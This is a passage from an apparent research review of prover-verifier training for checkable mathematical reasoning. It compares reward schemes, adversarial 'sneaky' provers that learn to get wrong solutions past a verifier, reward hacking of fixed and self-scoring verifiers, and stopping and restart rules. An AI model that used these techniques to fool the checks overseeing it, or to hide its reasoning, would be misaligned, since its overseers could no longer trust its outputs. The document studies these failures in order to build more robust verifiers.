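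Under the gated reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly within a round, but its solutions became convincing more slowly than under the signed reward. Early in training, the prover may still solve most problems correctly, and the formulas suggest that the gated reward can then favor a wrong solution even if it is unconvincing. Suppose the prover makes four attempts with the same scores as before, but only the least convincing one, at −1.5, is wrong. The gated reward gives −2 to the three correct solutions and −1.5 to the wrong one, so only the wrong one becomes more likely.

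The signed reward gives the same four solutions −1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The average is −1, so the clumsy wrong solution gains nothing. A wrong solution must be more convincing than the prover's other attempts to earn an above-average reward. Under the gated reward, the prover can first learn to make the easiest errors and only later learn to hide them.

This arithmetic is only an illustration, because PPO estimates the expected reward with a learned model, not from four attempts, and updates the prover on many problems at once. The two rewards also penalise misaligned solutions differently, only one centres the scores, and only one has a flat penalty for below-average scores. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference in training.

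### Learning the style instead of the mathematics

After the first round, most of the correct solutions in the verifier's training data come from the helpful prover and most of the incorrect ones from the sneaky prover. If the two roles write differently, the verifier can do well by recognising which one wrote a solution. For example, if 90% of helpful solutions and 5% of sneaky ones are correct, a verifier that checks no steps but accepts every helpful solution and rejects every sneaky one is right 92.5% of the time.

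That verifier would have learned nothing useful about incorrect solutions written in the helpful prover's style. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that once the roles have separated this way, the provers' solutions no longer help make the verifier more robust.

For every 400 steps of prover training, they measured separability by training a new, very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

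With the signed reward, a small classifier could tell the roles apart with an AUC close to 1 by the end of the first round. Separability then declined over the rounds, and the AUC stayed near 0.5 for the whole of the last one. With the gated reward, the roles remained highly separable throughout training. The classifier is probably too small to check the mathematics, so it must have relied mostly on surface features.

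The contrast fits the explanation, but separability could be an effect of the problem rather than its cause. A verifier that already checks the mathematics gives the sneaky prover an incentive to write like the helpful one, so low separability could result from robustness as well as cause it. The AUC could also be low in a late round because the sneaky prover is slower to start writing wrong solutions. While it still solves most problems correctly, there is little reason for its solutions to differ from the helpful prover's.

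A more direct test would break the link between role and correctness in the verifier's data by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each role. If training with the gated reward then improved, separability was probably the problem. Correct solutions from a late sneaky prover are rare, but researchers could take them from earlier checkpoints.

### How fair was the comparison?

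The gated reward may have performed poorly because Kirchner and colleagues reused a data mixture they had tuned for the signed reward. They had tuned the mixture so that robustness would rise, and robustness is also the main result on which the signed reward looks better. They acknowledge that other settings or more rounds might have helped.

The comparison also leaves out legibility. The paper describes the signed reward as the most effective of the three for improving legibility, but human evaluators never tested the gated reward because its training had gone worse. People might find the helpful prover's solutions just as easy to check under the gated reward. The helpful prover still had to convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover with its own style does not obviously make the helpful prover's writing worse.

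The gated reward seems to produce somewhat weaker attacks on a finished verifier than the other two rewards, because their attacks on the main run's verifiers kept succeeding for longer. This is consistent with the gated prover's slower gain in convincingness during training, although both results come from the same model family and the same problems.

Kim and Lee remove the reversal from the signed reward by giving −2 both to misaligned solutions and to those with below-average scores. They do not compare this version with the original.

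### Rewarding convincingness alone

The theorem's first condition matters because a prover with no assigned role never has to look for incorrect solutions. Suppose a verifier scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect one 0.9. A prover rewarded for convincingness alone would write only correct solutions, and the verifier would make no errors on them. But the verifier would be far from sound, and a sneaky prover would expose this immediately.

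The verifiers made enough mistakes that the prover found wrong solutions they would accept, even without being told to look for them. Training on these solutions generally made later verifiers harder to fool in the same way, but there is no good evidence that it also made solutions easier for people to check.

This setup might suffer less from separability, because a single prover writes both correct and incorrect solutions. However, the prover's style changes during a round. If correct solutions come mostly from early checkpoints and incorrect ones from late checkpoints, the verifier could still learn to tell them apart by style. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions when they sampled from the checkpoints, which may prevent this, but they did not measure separability for this reward.

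More recent work on fixed verifiers finds the same kind of over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of models on 76–82% of judgements, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. The model trained against the weaker verifier peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, while the model trained against the stronger one had reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint and was still improving. The stronger verifier reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, as the panel still rejected some of the criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy.

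Models exploit only some verifier errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against several deliberately degraded verifiers, while an exact verifier scored every response in the background. The model exploited the errors where the verifier gave too high a score to something the model could do. This is one argument for a sneaky role, which widens the range of verifier mistakes that a prover can trigger.

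Rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier is much more dangerous if the two share weights. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model writes and scores responses. It can raise its reward by writing better responses or by scoring more leniently, and ordinary training does not distinguish between the two. In a naive version of this setup, the verifier drifted towards approving everything, and the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. Kirchner and colleagues avoid this by using a separate verifier that stays frozen while the prover trains.

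### A sneaky role without credit for clumsy errors

The recent reward most similar to the gated reward comes from *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a critic to find errors in single steps of mathematical reasoning. A sneaky generator takes a correct step from another model's solution and rewrites it with an error. The generator earns +1 if the new step is harmful and the critic misses the error, and −1 if the critic catches the error or the step turns out to be harmless.

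To decide whether an altered step is harmful, the researchers have a language model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They count the alteration as an error only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

Only a wrong step can earn a positive reward, as under the gated reward for a sneaky prover when scores are centred. But a wrong step that the critic catches earns no more than a harmless one, so the generator gains nothing from obvious errors. In this respect the design is closer to the signed reward.

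Separability could have been a problem here too. The critic was trained on correct steps from ordinary models and incorrect steps from the sneaky generator, so it could have learned to recognise the generator's style. It evidently learned more than that, because its accuracy at finding errors also rose on two human-labelled benchmarks that the generator did not write, from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K.

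Chen and colleagues also found that the critic learned more from a well-matched opponent. The first sneaky generator was weaker than the first critic, and the gap had widened after both were trained for one round. The researchers therefore produced the next round's data by pairing the updated generator with the older critic. A reward of +1 or −1 provides little training signal when one side nearly always wins, which may explain why a closer match helped.

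### When telling styles apart helps

Separability is not always harmful. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) improved a model's accuracy by training it with a discriminator that learned partly to distinguish the model's reasoning from reference reasoning. The model earns reward for a correct final answer and for the share of its reasoning that the discriminator accepts. The discriminator judges short sections of reasoning. It earns one reward for distinguishing generated sections from reference ones and another for verdicts that agree with whether the final answer was correct.

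They tested these two rewards separately and together, with a 7-billion-parameter reasoner and a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, training for correct answers alone gave an accuracy of 56.3%, and adding a fixed discriminator gave 58.6%. Training the discriminator raised this to 59.4% with the correctness reward, 60.2% with the reward for recognising reference reasoning, and 61.3% with both. The last three results differ only slightly, but their order was the same on the 2025 competition.

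Recognising style can help here because no model is rewarded for being wrong. The reasoner gets a higher reward for writing like the reference solutions, which are reasonable to copy. In the prover-verifier game, however, the sneaky prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier of wrong solutions, and the next sneaky prover can imitate the style the verifier has learned to accept.

The same pressure might reduce separability in the game. In a separate demonstration, Liu and colleagues used a discriminator to make a model's reasoning resemble Gemini's. Human experts could then tell the two apart 55.9% of the time, down from 82.3%. A sneaky prover could likewise earn extra reward for solutions that a small classifier mistakes for helpful ones. This would force it to hide its errors in the mathematics, although it might also make the reward harder to optimise.

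### How much should the verifier's score count?

Most methods that train a generator and verifier together aim for accuracy, not legibility, and give the verifier less influence than Kirchner and colleagues do. *RL Tango* (2025) combines a reward for the correct final answer with the verifier's judgement of each step. In the version that uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the step rewards start with a weight of 0.1 and the final-answer reward with 0.9. The step weight then decays towards 0.001 to limit reward hacking later in training. This version averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO alone.

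The verifier helped only if it was also learning. In a smaller experiment on joining the last letters of words, a generator paired with a frozen verifier made no progress for the first 20 steps and finished with lower accuracy than one trained without a verifier. The accuracy of the generator with the frozen verifier began to rise as the weight on the verifier's poor step judgements fell. *STRIDE* (2026) likewise identifies conflict between step rewards and the true outcome as a source of instability in this kind of training.

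A decaying weight would fit poorly with a game meant to produce checkable solutions. By the end of training, the prover would get almost no reward for convincing the verifier, and its solutions might drift towards those of the correctness-only baseline.

*V₁* (2026) goes further and leaves the verifier's score out of the generator's reward altogether. One model learns both to write code and to score pairs of its own solutions, and its code is rewarded for passing all the tests. Training still failed in two ways. In the first, the verifier scored every solution near 0.5, which is never badly wrong but carries no information. *V₁* fixed this by rewarding the verifier only when its score was within 0.2 of the truth (1 for a correct solution, 0 for an incorrect one). A score of 0.9 for a correct solution then earns 0.9, but a score of 0.5 earns nothing.

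In the second failure, the model wrote empty or trivially wrong solutions because these were easy to judge, which earned the verifier a high reward. The researchers prevented this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution. The prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game has no incentive to write such solutions, because it is a separate model from the verifier and earns nothing when the verifier is accurate.

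*RL Tango*'s verifier failed in the opposite way to *Soft-SVeRL*'s. Early in training, most of the generator's solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. Giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions fixed this. Kirchner and colleagues' balanced data serves the same purpose, and their comparison loss also discourages a verifier from giving every solution the same score.

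Another option is to reward the prover for admitting its mistakes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier found faults. It therefore made the accuracy of this self-assessment part of the reward, which encourages the model to find and fix errors before it finishes. The provers in the 2021 and 2024 games have no comparable incentive, and in the erasure channel the prover learns to stop admitting that it has no proof. Rewarding honesty might make helpful solutions easier to check, but it would not replace the sneaky prover, whose wrong solutions give the verifier examples of dishonesty to learn from.

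## How do initialisation, restarts and early stopping affect the outcome?

Initialisation mattered a good deal in the 2021 game, where it helped determine whether the verifier used the prover's messages at all. It seems to matter less for language models, which can already process each other's text. The language-model studies restart both models every round, which probably prevents some failures, but nobody seems to have compared this with continuous training in the game. Stopping rules change what the next verifier learns from and can make training look more reliable than it is.

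### What the prover knows at the start

A prover with random weights sends meaningless messages, so the game can easily fall into the coordination problem, with a verifier that ignores every message. To make this less likely on FindThePlus, the task with the coloured plus sign, Anil and colleagues first trained the prover to classify the images for 100 steps, which brought its accuracy to about 80%. Its first messages in the game were then likely to correlate with the sign's colour, so the verifier could benefit from using them.

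Continuing to train the prover on classification during the game sped up training considerably. Training it on a second task, image reconstruction, made no significant difference. Neither task helped in the erasure channel game, probably because it is so simple. Anil and colleagues describe pretraining as helpful but not essential.

This method risks teaching the verifier to depend on a "tell", a message that correlates with the right answer, which a reliable verifier shouldn't do. But the prover is trained to get a "yes" whatever the colour, so it gains by removing the tell during the game. The verifier then has to check the part of the image that the prover points to.

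Pretraining the prover to convergence made the results worse. Anil and colleagues link this to neural collapse, in which a classifier trained for a long time represents all examples of a class almost identically. If that happened here, the prover would send almost the same message for every image with a blue plus, and the message would no longer contain the plus's position. They left closer study of this to later work.

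Initialisation mattered less for Kirchner and colleagues, whose training followed much the same course without the light finetuning on mathematics. One reason is that their prover and verifier were language models that could already read English. On FindThePlus, a message is a list of 32 numbers with no agreed meaning, so the prover and verifier have to invent a way to communicate. The 2024 verifier also trains before the prover does, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so it has to read them to do better than chance.

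The models in the 2024 test also kept their general pretraining, so the test removed only a small part of what they knew. It doesn't show that the game would work with a prover that starts out weak. Kim and Lee's prover initially solved fewer than a tenth of the problems, and they found training too slow until they gave the sneaky prover the correct answers and rescaled the verifier's scores.

Nobody seems to have tested the opposite extreme, a prover already trained heavily for correctness. In the 2024 baseline, such training made solutions harder for people to check. A game that started from such a prover would have to restore legibility instead of preserving it, and the KL penalty would pull the prover back towards its original, less legible style. The experiment would be useful because developers now train many reasoning models this way.

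### How often each model updates

Anil and colleagues often updated the verifier several times for each prover update. This helped most early in training, when the verifier was most likely to start ignoring the prover. On the erasure channel they tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 verifier updates and settled on five, which made training more stable and consistent. On FindThePlus, one update worked just as well and training converged faster.

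Later in training, whenever the verifier's accuracy on FindThePlus stayed above 75% for 20 consecutive steps, Anil and colleagues increased the number of prover updates per step, up to a maximum of 15. A verifier can be right most of the time because the prover has not yet found its weaknesses. Extra prover updates expose those weaknesses sooner, and Anil and colleagues found that this sped up the final move from a nearly robust verifier to a fully robust one. The extra updates also bring the prover closer to its best response before the verifier changes, as the verifier-leading equilibrium requires.

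They also used label smoothing with a strength of 0.05. Without it, a verifier in the erasure channel could give "yes" a probability of zero after the message "0", and the prover's loss for sending that message would be infinite. With smoothing, the verifier's best probability for "yes" is about 0.045 and the loss is 3.09, which still gives the prover a strong incentive to avoid the message.

Even with these methods, Anil and colleagues found it crucial to tune the erasure channel game, using batches of 2,000 examples instead of 500 and networks 100 units wide instead of 32. The game has only two inputs and a known solution, and theory guarantees that an idealised version converges. Neural networks may therefore need more capacity to learn a checking rule than the rule seems to require.

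The language-model studies switch between training the prover and training the verifier much less often. The prover trains for thousands of steps against a frozen verifier, so it has plenty of time to find an exploit, and the verifier can't adapt to it until the next round.

### Why restart both models?

Kirchner and colleagues don't explain why they return both models to their original weights each round, but the choice has clear advantages.

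Restarting the prover from the original model each round reduces the lasting damage from a bad round. A prover that continued from the end of one round would begin the next already trained to write convincing wrong solutions, and it would often be less accurate in its helpful role. It could also drift further from ordinary writing every round, unless the KL penalty still compared it with the original model.

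Restarting the sneaky prover also makes rounds comparable. The number of steps it needs to exploit the verifier is a useful measure of robustness only if it starts each round with the same ability. A sneaky prover that kept its weights might break the next verifier quickly because it was already good at deception, even if the verifier had improved.

The drawback is that each prover has to relearn everything. The final helpful prover in the main run had trained for only one round of reinforcement learning. Helpful provers' accuracy still rose from round to round, so the better verifiers, or the longer rounds they made possible, more than made up for the lost training.

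The closest controlled test comes from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns people's preferences and a language model then learns to score well with it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this process four times with a 410-million-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, and the reward models they trained had 70 or 160 million parameters. They compared three ways to start each round:

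- return to the original finetuned model
- continue from the last round's model
- start from a weighted average of the last round's initial and final weights

Returning to the original model was robust, but it limited how much training could improve the model. With the alternatives, the model often failed to recover after over-optimising in an early round. Wolf and colleagues had warned that continued training might leave the model with too little variety in its responses to keep learning, or with bad behaviours it could not unlearn.

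This is fairly good evidence for restarting the prover, although their model had no sneaky role. A sneaky prover is deliberately trained to behave badly, so continuing from its weights might be even riskier. The experiment doesn't test whether restarting the verifier helps, because the reward model was reset to its original weights in every version.

Continuous training can work when the two models cooperate. *RL Tango* alternates between blocks of generator and verifier training without restarting either model, and both improve. But a failure can persist. Early in training, the verifier tends to reject everything, and *RL Tango* describes this behaviour as locally stable, meaning small updates usually do not correct it.

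A restart would not have fixed that problem either, because the cause was a shortage of correct solutions in the training data. *RL Tango* prevented the collapse by weighting each solution by the inverse square root of the number in its class, correct or incorrect. This only partly corrects the imbalance. If 10% of solutions are correct, each one gets three times the weight of an incorrect one, so correct solutions still have only a quarter of the total weight.

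*CoVerRL* (2026) trains a generator and verifier together without known answers, taking the most common answer as correct. It uses equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples. In a comparison run without this balance, the verifier came to reject everything, and accuracy after checking fell from about 45% to nearly zero. First-attempt accuracy then collapsed too and stayed very low. The two runs also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the balance may not explain the whole difference. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, which also balances its data, a restart would limit how long such a failure lasted.

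### Which past solutions to keep

A restarted verifier can learn about earlier attacks only from its training data. The prover restarts from the same weights each time, so it may well find the same exploits again. If the data no longer contained the old attacks, the two models could keep cycling through the same exploits and defences.

Kirchner and colleagues' mixture gives every past round an equal share of a fixed total, whereas Kim and Lee, in their own version of the game, double the weight with each round. With five rounds of data, Kim and Lee's shares from oldest to newest are about 3%, 6%, 13%, 26% and 52%, compared with 20% each in an equal mixture. With eight rounds, the oldest contributes about 0.4%.

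Doubling gives the verifier more practice on the latest attacks, which are probably the hardest to detect. Equal shares protect better against older attacks, but if the total is fixed, each round contributes less as training goes on. Nobody has compared the two mixtures with everything else held constant.

In their code-checking experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day use expert iteration, which finetunes a model on its own successful attempts. Both models restart and then train on every attempt of their own that earned a positive reward in any earlier round. The prover therefore benefits from earlier rounds too, whereas in Kirchner and colleagues' game only the verifier does.

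Wolf and colleagues found that keeping all past data worked much better than using only the latest comparisons or taking a fixed-size sample from every round. The worst combination was fixed-size samples with a language model that continued training from its last weights.

This result may not count against Kirchner and colleagues' fixed-size mixture, because the comparison also changes the amount of data. Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on 1,000 instructions per round, so by the fourth round a reward model trained on all the data had about four times as much as one trained on a fixed-size sample. The benefit may come from having more data rather than from how much of it is old. Kirchner and colleagues had also enlarged their dataset to avoid a shortage.

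### When to stop a round

Researchers have ended training in quite different ways.

| Experiment | When training ends |
|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, main run | The sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| Same, gated reward | As above, and the sneaky prover's accuracy is below 5% |
| Same, convincingness alone | Average accuracy over the last 80 steps falls below 20% |
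| Same, other runs | After 4,000 or 8,000 steps per round |
| Kim and Lee | The sneaky prover's smoothed score passes the helpful prover's, or after 8 passes through the data |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, code | After eight rounds |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, graphs | After 5,000 steps |
| Anil and colleagues, erasure channel | The frozen verifier's precision and recall both reach 1 |

Smoothing the scores prevents one unusual batch from ending a round. In Kim and Lee's rule, each new step contributes 2% of the running average. If the gap between the two scores closes at a steady rate, the smoothed scores cross about 49 steps after the raw scores, a small delay compared with a round of several thousand steps.

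A rule that compares average scores can miss a serious weakness in the verifier. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions score 1 on average. If 10% of the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score 3 and the rest score −1, their average is −0.6, so the round continues even though one incorrect solution in ten has fooled the verifier. Reinforcement learning would normally make such solutions more common, which would soon end the round. But if the round reaches its step limit first, the verifier may look robust when it isn't.

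The stopping rule also affects how good the helpful prover becomes. In the main run, a round ends when the sneaky prover succeeds, so a more robust verifier makes the round longer and gives the helpful prover more training. Some of the helpful prover's improvement over the rounds could come from this extra training. It is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and rounds that did not. But they don't publish a direct comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

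A helpful prover's accuracy tends to dip at the end of a round, so that is also not the best time to pick one. The main human study still used the last checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from each round. An earlier checkpoint might have been more accurate, but nobody knows whether its solutions would have been as easy to read.

More training doesn't necessarily correct a verifier's mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that a model trained against a verifier with systematic errors may stop improving or even collapse. In one experiment, an exact verifier replaced the faulty one at regular intervals. When the errors caused only a plateau, using the exact verifier once every 10 steps solved most of the problem. When the errors would otherwise have caused a collapse, occasional use only slowed it, but using the exact verifier every second step prevented it.

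In that last case, the model still learned to include the pattern that fooled the faulty verifier, but it did so in correct solutions. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so its rewards no longer favoured one solution over another, and only the exact verifier still affected what the model learned.

Kirchner and colleagues' main reward uses the correct answer at every training step. When they rewarded convincingness alone, the correct answers affected training only between rounds, which were thousands of steps apart. Within a round, little except the small KL penalty and the stopping rule limited the fall in the prover's accuracy. The rule stops training only after accuracy has fallen below 20%, which is useful for collecting the verifier's mistakes but leaves a poor prover at the end.

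### Stopping while solutions are still readable

None of these rules measures legibility, and Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled rule that would. Judging by the contractors' results, stopping the correctness-only baseline at 3,000 steps would have reduced the loss of legibility but not prevented it.

The number of rounds also matters. In the main run, legibility fell before it recovered, so a developer who stopped after the first round or two could have concluded that the game made solutions harder to read. But more rounds may not help indefinitely. In Wolf and colleagues' RLHF experiment, most methods gained less after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

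One possible rule is to have people judge a small sample of solutions at regular intervals and stop training when they begin to make more mistakes. This would be slow, since the main 2024 study needed nearly 16,000 judgements to compare a handful of checkpoints. A frozen small model could replace the human judges more cheaply, if its mistakes rose and fell with theirs. Nobody seems to have tested either rule in the game.

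### Choosing the best checkpoint

The 2021 results are the clearest case of stopping and selection shaping reported success. On the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues trained until the frozen verifier had perfect precision and recall, then reported those scores. This shows that training can reach a reliable verifier, but not how often it does or whether the verifier stays reliable if training continues.

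Selecting among checkpoints and runs could affect the results more on FindThePlus, where the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Anil and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best against directly optimised messages, and reported the best of four runs with different random seeds. The published figure of 0.99 against those messages is therefore a maximum rather than a typical result.

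Choosing the best of four runs can hide a high failure rate. If only 30% of runs produced a good verifier, at least one of four would do so with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Choosing the best checkpoint within each run raises the chance further, because a verifier that is good only briefly still counts as a success.

Checkpoint selection probably doesn't explain the difference between the game and cooperative training, because training with a cooperative prover gives the verifier no incentive to reject false claims. The score of 1.0 against a further-trained prover is more convincing than the 0.99, because Anil and colleagues chose the checkpoint using the attack that gave the 0.99. They also report that the verifier reached a perfect score against the further-trained prover long before that checkpoint.

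Later work reports more fully how results vary between runs. Hammond and Adam-Day show the average and spread over 10 seeds, and Wolf and colleagues use eight seeds for most methods and four for one. The language-model sweep over verifier sizes has no comparable figures. Tuning its data mixture for robustness was a milder form of selection than choosing the best checkpoint, but it also favours successful results.

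Choosing a good checkpoint is reasonable if the aim is to use the verifier rather than to estimate how reliably training works. A developer could select the checkpoint using one attack, test it against others, and report how many runs produced a verifier that passed. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. Performance can also get worse with more training, so the developer would need to test the exact checkpoint they plan to deploy.

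## Does separating solving from explaining make training more stable?

Separating solving from explaining protects accuracy because the explaining model can copy its answer from the solving model, but it is much less clear whether the separation makes the rest of training more stable. Kim and Lee at KAIST proposed it in February 2026 as a remedy for the legibility tax. Their experiment was small, and researchers have since made a single model's reasoning easier to check without reducing its accuracy.

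### Where the legibility tax comes from

In the 2024 study, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, while the prover trained only for correctness solved about 80%. The need to write checkable solutions may not account for all of this 20-point gap.

One likely cause is that the prover works out its answer in the same text that the verifier scores as a proof. Training may therefore remove steps that help the prover calculate but lower the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues accept that this may have limited accuracy and that their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic.

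The sneaky role is another likely cause. Only about half of the prover's attempts train it to answer correctly, while the rest train the same weights to give wrong answers. This may also explain why the helpful prover's accuracy dips late in training.

As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely, then training a second to turn that reasoning into a well-written proof. They also suggested this for safety, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks might teach it to hide its intentions.

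### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee first train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, reads a problem and one of the solver's solutions and writes a new solution. It has two roles:

- The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer, whether or not it is right.
- The sneaky translator also gets the true answer, and must argue convincingly for a different one.

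The verifier scores the new solution, as in the ordinary game. The solver and translator start from the same Llama-2 model, and one translator plays both roles.

Kim and Lee's theorem keeps the two conditions on the prover's reward from the 2024 theorem, but the faithful translator is now role-aligned when its answer matches the solver's. They prove that a faithful translator and a verifier form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky translator exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and checking is complete and sound.

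The proof needs one new case, in which the solver is wrong and both roles write solutions with wrong answers. A sound verifier scores such solutions 0 however the translator writes them, so the faithful translator can do no better than keep the wrong answer. The theorem therefore holds even if the solver is always wrong. It guarantees that the verifier can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it does not ensure that the solver produces any right answers.

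### What the sign flip does

In training, the translator writes four solutions for each solver solution and role. Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores for these four to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If v′ is the rescaled score, the reward is:

- −2 if the solution is not role-aligned
- −2 if it is role-aligned but v′ is 0 or below
- v′ if it is role-aligned and v′ is above 0, except in the next case
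- −v′ if v′ is above 0 and the faithful translator has kept a wrong answer from the solver

The sign flip in the last line is meant to discourage the faithful translator from making the solver's wrong answers look right. Under the theorem's reward, the translator would gain by doing so. That does no harm if the verifier is sound, but a real verifier makes mistakes, and the translator would learn to exploit them.

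Separating solving from explaining only partly stabilizes training, because the flat penalty for below-average scores still applies. For example, if four faithful translations have rescaled scores of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the last two are penalized even though they are faithful.

| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
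| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the average reward is −1.45, so training makes both of the more convincing translations more likely. With any four attempts, v′ can't exceed about 1.73, so an above-average translation of a wrong answer always gets a higher reward than a below-average one.

The flip therefore removes the incentive to be as convincing as possible, but the translator still gets a higher reward for being slightly more convincing than average. It gets no extra reward for exposing the solver's mistake, and it gets a reward of −2 for correcting the answer. Giving every faithful translation of a wrong answer a reward of −v′ would favour the least convincing one, but it might just teach the translator to write gibberish when it detects a likely error.

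### Why accuracy held up

On 1,024 test problems, the decoupled system was right 56.9% of the time, about as often as the trained solver (57.0%) and far more often than the prover from the rerun of the ordinary game (22.3%). The faithful translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of problems, changing only about two.

The translator's 57% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, while the ordinary prover has to find the answer itself. A translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the answer would score the same, so a developer can no longer use accuracy to detect that solutions have degenerated or, as in the library example, lost a step.

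The faithful and sneaky translators are the same model, yet faithfulness rose to nearly 100% and did not fall late in the round, so sharing weights with a sneaky role doesn't always damage the other role. This may be because copying an answer, unlike solving a problem, is too easy for the sneaky training to disrupt.

### Is the training more stable?

Kim and Lee's rerun of the ordinary game looks unstable by comparison, because the helpful prover's accuracy fell within rounds and the legibility tax was 35 points, much higher than in 2024.

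But the rerun differed from the 2024 game in several ways, and its prover had no separate reasoning stage before the proof. Kim and Lee suspect that the lack of this stage added to the legibility tax. The solver could work through a problem in text that no verifier scored, while the ordinary prover could only reason within the proof itself.

Kim and Lee's training method may have widened the gap further. They trained only a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of weights added to the model. The solver's adapter only had to learn to get answers right, while in the ordinary game an adapter of the same size also had to learn to convince the verifier and be wrong on demand. Kim and Lee also don't state which round's prover scored 22.3%, so part of the gap could come from testing it after its accuracy had started to fall.

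There is little evidence that the decoupled game itself is stable. Kim and Lee trained for eight rounds but plot only the first two, and the only sign that the verifier became more robust is that the second round's attack took longer. They don't report any separate attacks on the verifier or how often it accepts right and wrong solutions.

One reason to expect the verifier to learn better in the decoupled game is that recognising which role wrote a solution is a less useful shortcut there. The faithful translator passes on all the solver's mistakes, so the verifier also sees wrong answers in the faithful style. If the solver were right 57% of the time and every sneaky solution were wrong, a verifier that accepted every faithful solution and rejected every sneaky one would be right about 78% of the time. With a 95% accurate solver, the same shortcut would be right about 97% of the time, so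 this benefit of decoupling would mostly disappear as solvers improved. Nobody has measured whether the two roles' styles are harder to tell apart in this game.

A fairer test would let the ordinary prover reason privately first, then show the verifier only the proof that follows. If accuracy recovered, the benefit would come from separating the reasoning from the proof rather than from using two models. No published follow-up seems to have tried this in a prover-verifier game.

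### Single models that stay accurate

Related work suggests that one model can often both solve problems and explain its solutions. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a method called PRoSFI. The model explains each step in ordinary language, then writes that step's conclusion in formal notation, along with the rule it used and the earlier steps it relied on. A formal prover, a program that checks logical deductions, tests every step. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if all the steps pass and 0.3 if any fail, while a wrong answer earns at most 0.1.

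On the hard puzzles, the PRoSFI model was right 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.3% for a model trained only for correct answers, so training for checkable steps did not visibly reduce accuracy. The PRoSFI model also gave both a right answer and valid reasoning in 76.1% of its solutions, compared with 22.0% for the other model, as judged by a separate language model.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Its model, PROOF-R1, first writes a free-form analysis and then a series of formal steps. Suppose the premises are that managers have access to a building and that Alex is not a manager, and the model concludes that Alex lacks access. The checker tests whether the premises could be true while Alex has access. They could, since Alex might have access for another reason, so the checker rejects the step and later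 steps can't rely on it. When the final answer is right, steps that don't contribute to it get no credit. PROOF-R1 improved accuracy on three sets of logic problems with four different starting models.

Both methods avoid the hardest part of the prover-verifier game because their checker is a fixed program that applies the rules of logic. It has no learned weaknesses for a prover to exploit, and it can't become unstable during training. The problems also come with their premises already in formal notation. Most reasoning in ordinary language would first have to be translated, and the translation could be wrong. Even in PRoSFI, the formal steps can all pass while the written explanation contains a flaw that those steps don't cover.

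A learned checker can also work. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning is enough to determine its answer. They removed the answer from the reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini infer it twice, once with the question and once without. If the two inferred answers matched, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Training a 3-billion-parameter model only for correct answers lowered this measure on 17 of 40 tasks. Rewarding the model for sufficient reasoning and for reasoning that affected its answer improved both properties and matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

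Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the sufficiency test is lenient, because reasoning can pass without including every necessary step. The test also has no sneaky role, so it doesn't check whether a model could get a wrong answer past the checker. Tandem training, which also has no adversary, likewise kept a single model's accuracy while making its reasoning easier for a weaker model to continue. These methods show that reasoning can be made checkable without losing much accuracy, but not whether the adversarial part of the game itself reduces accuracy.

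### When a separate translator might still help

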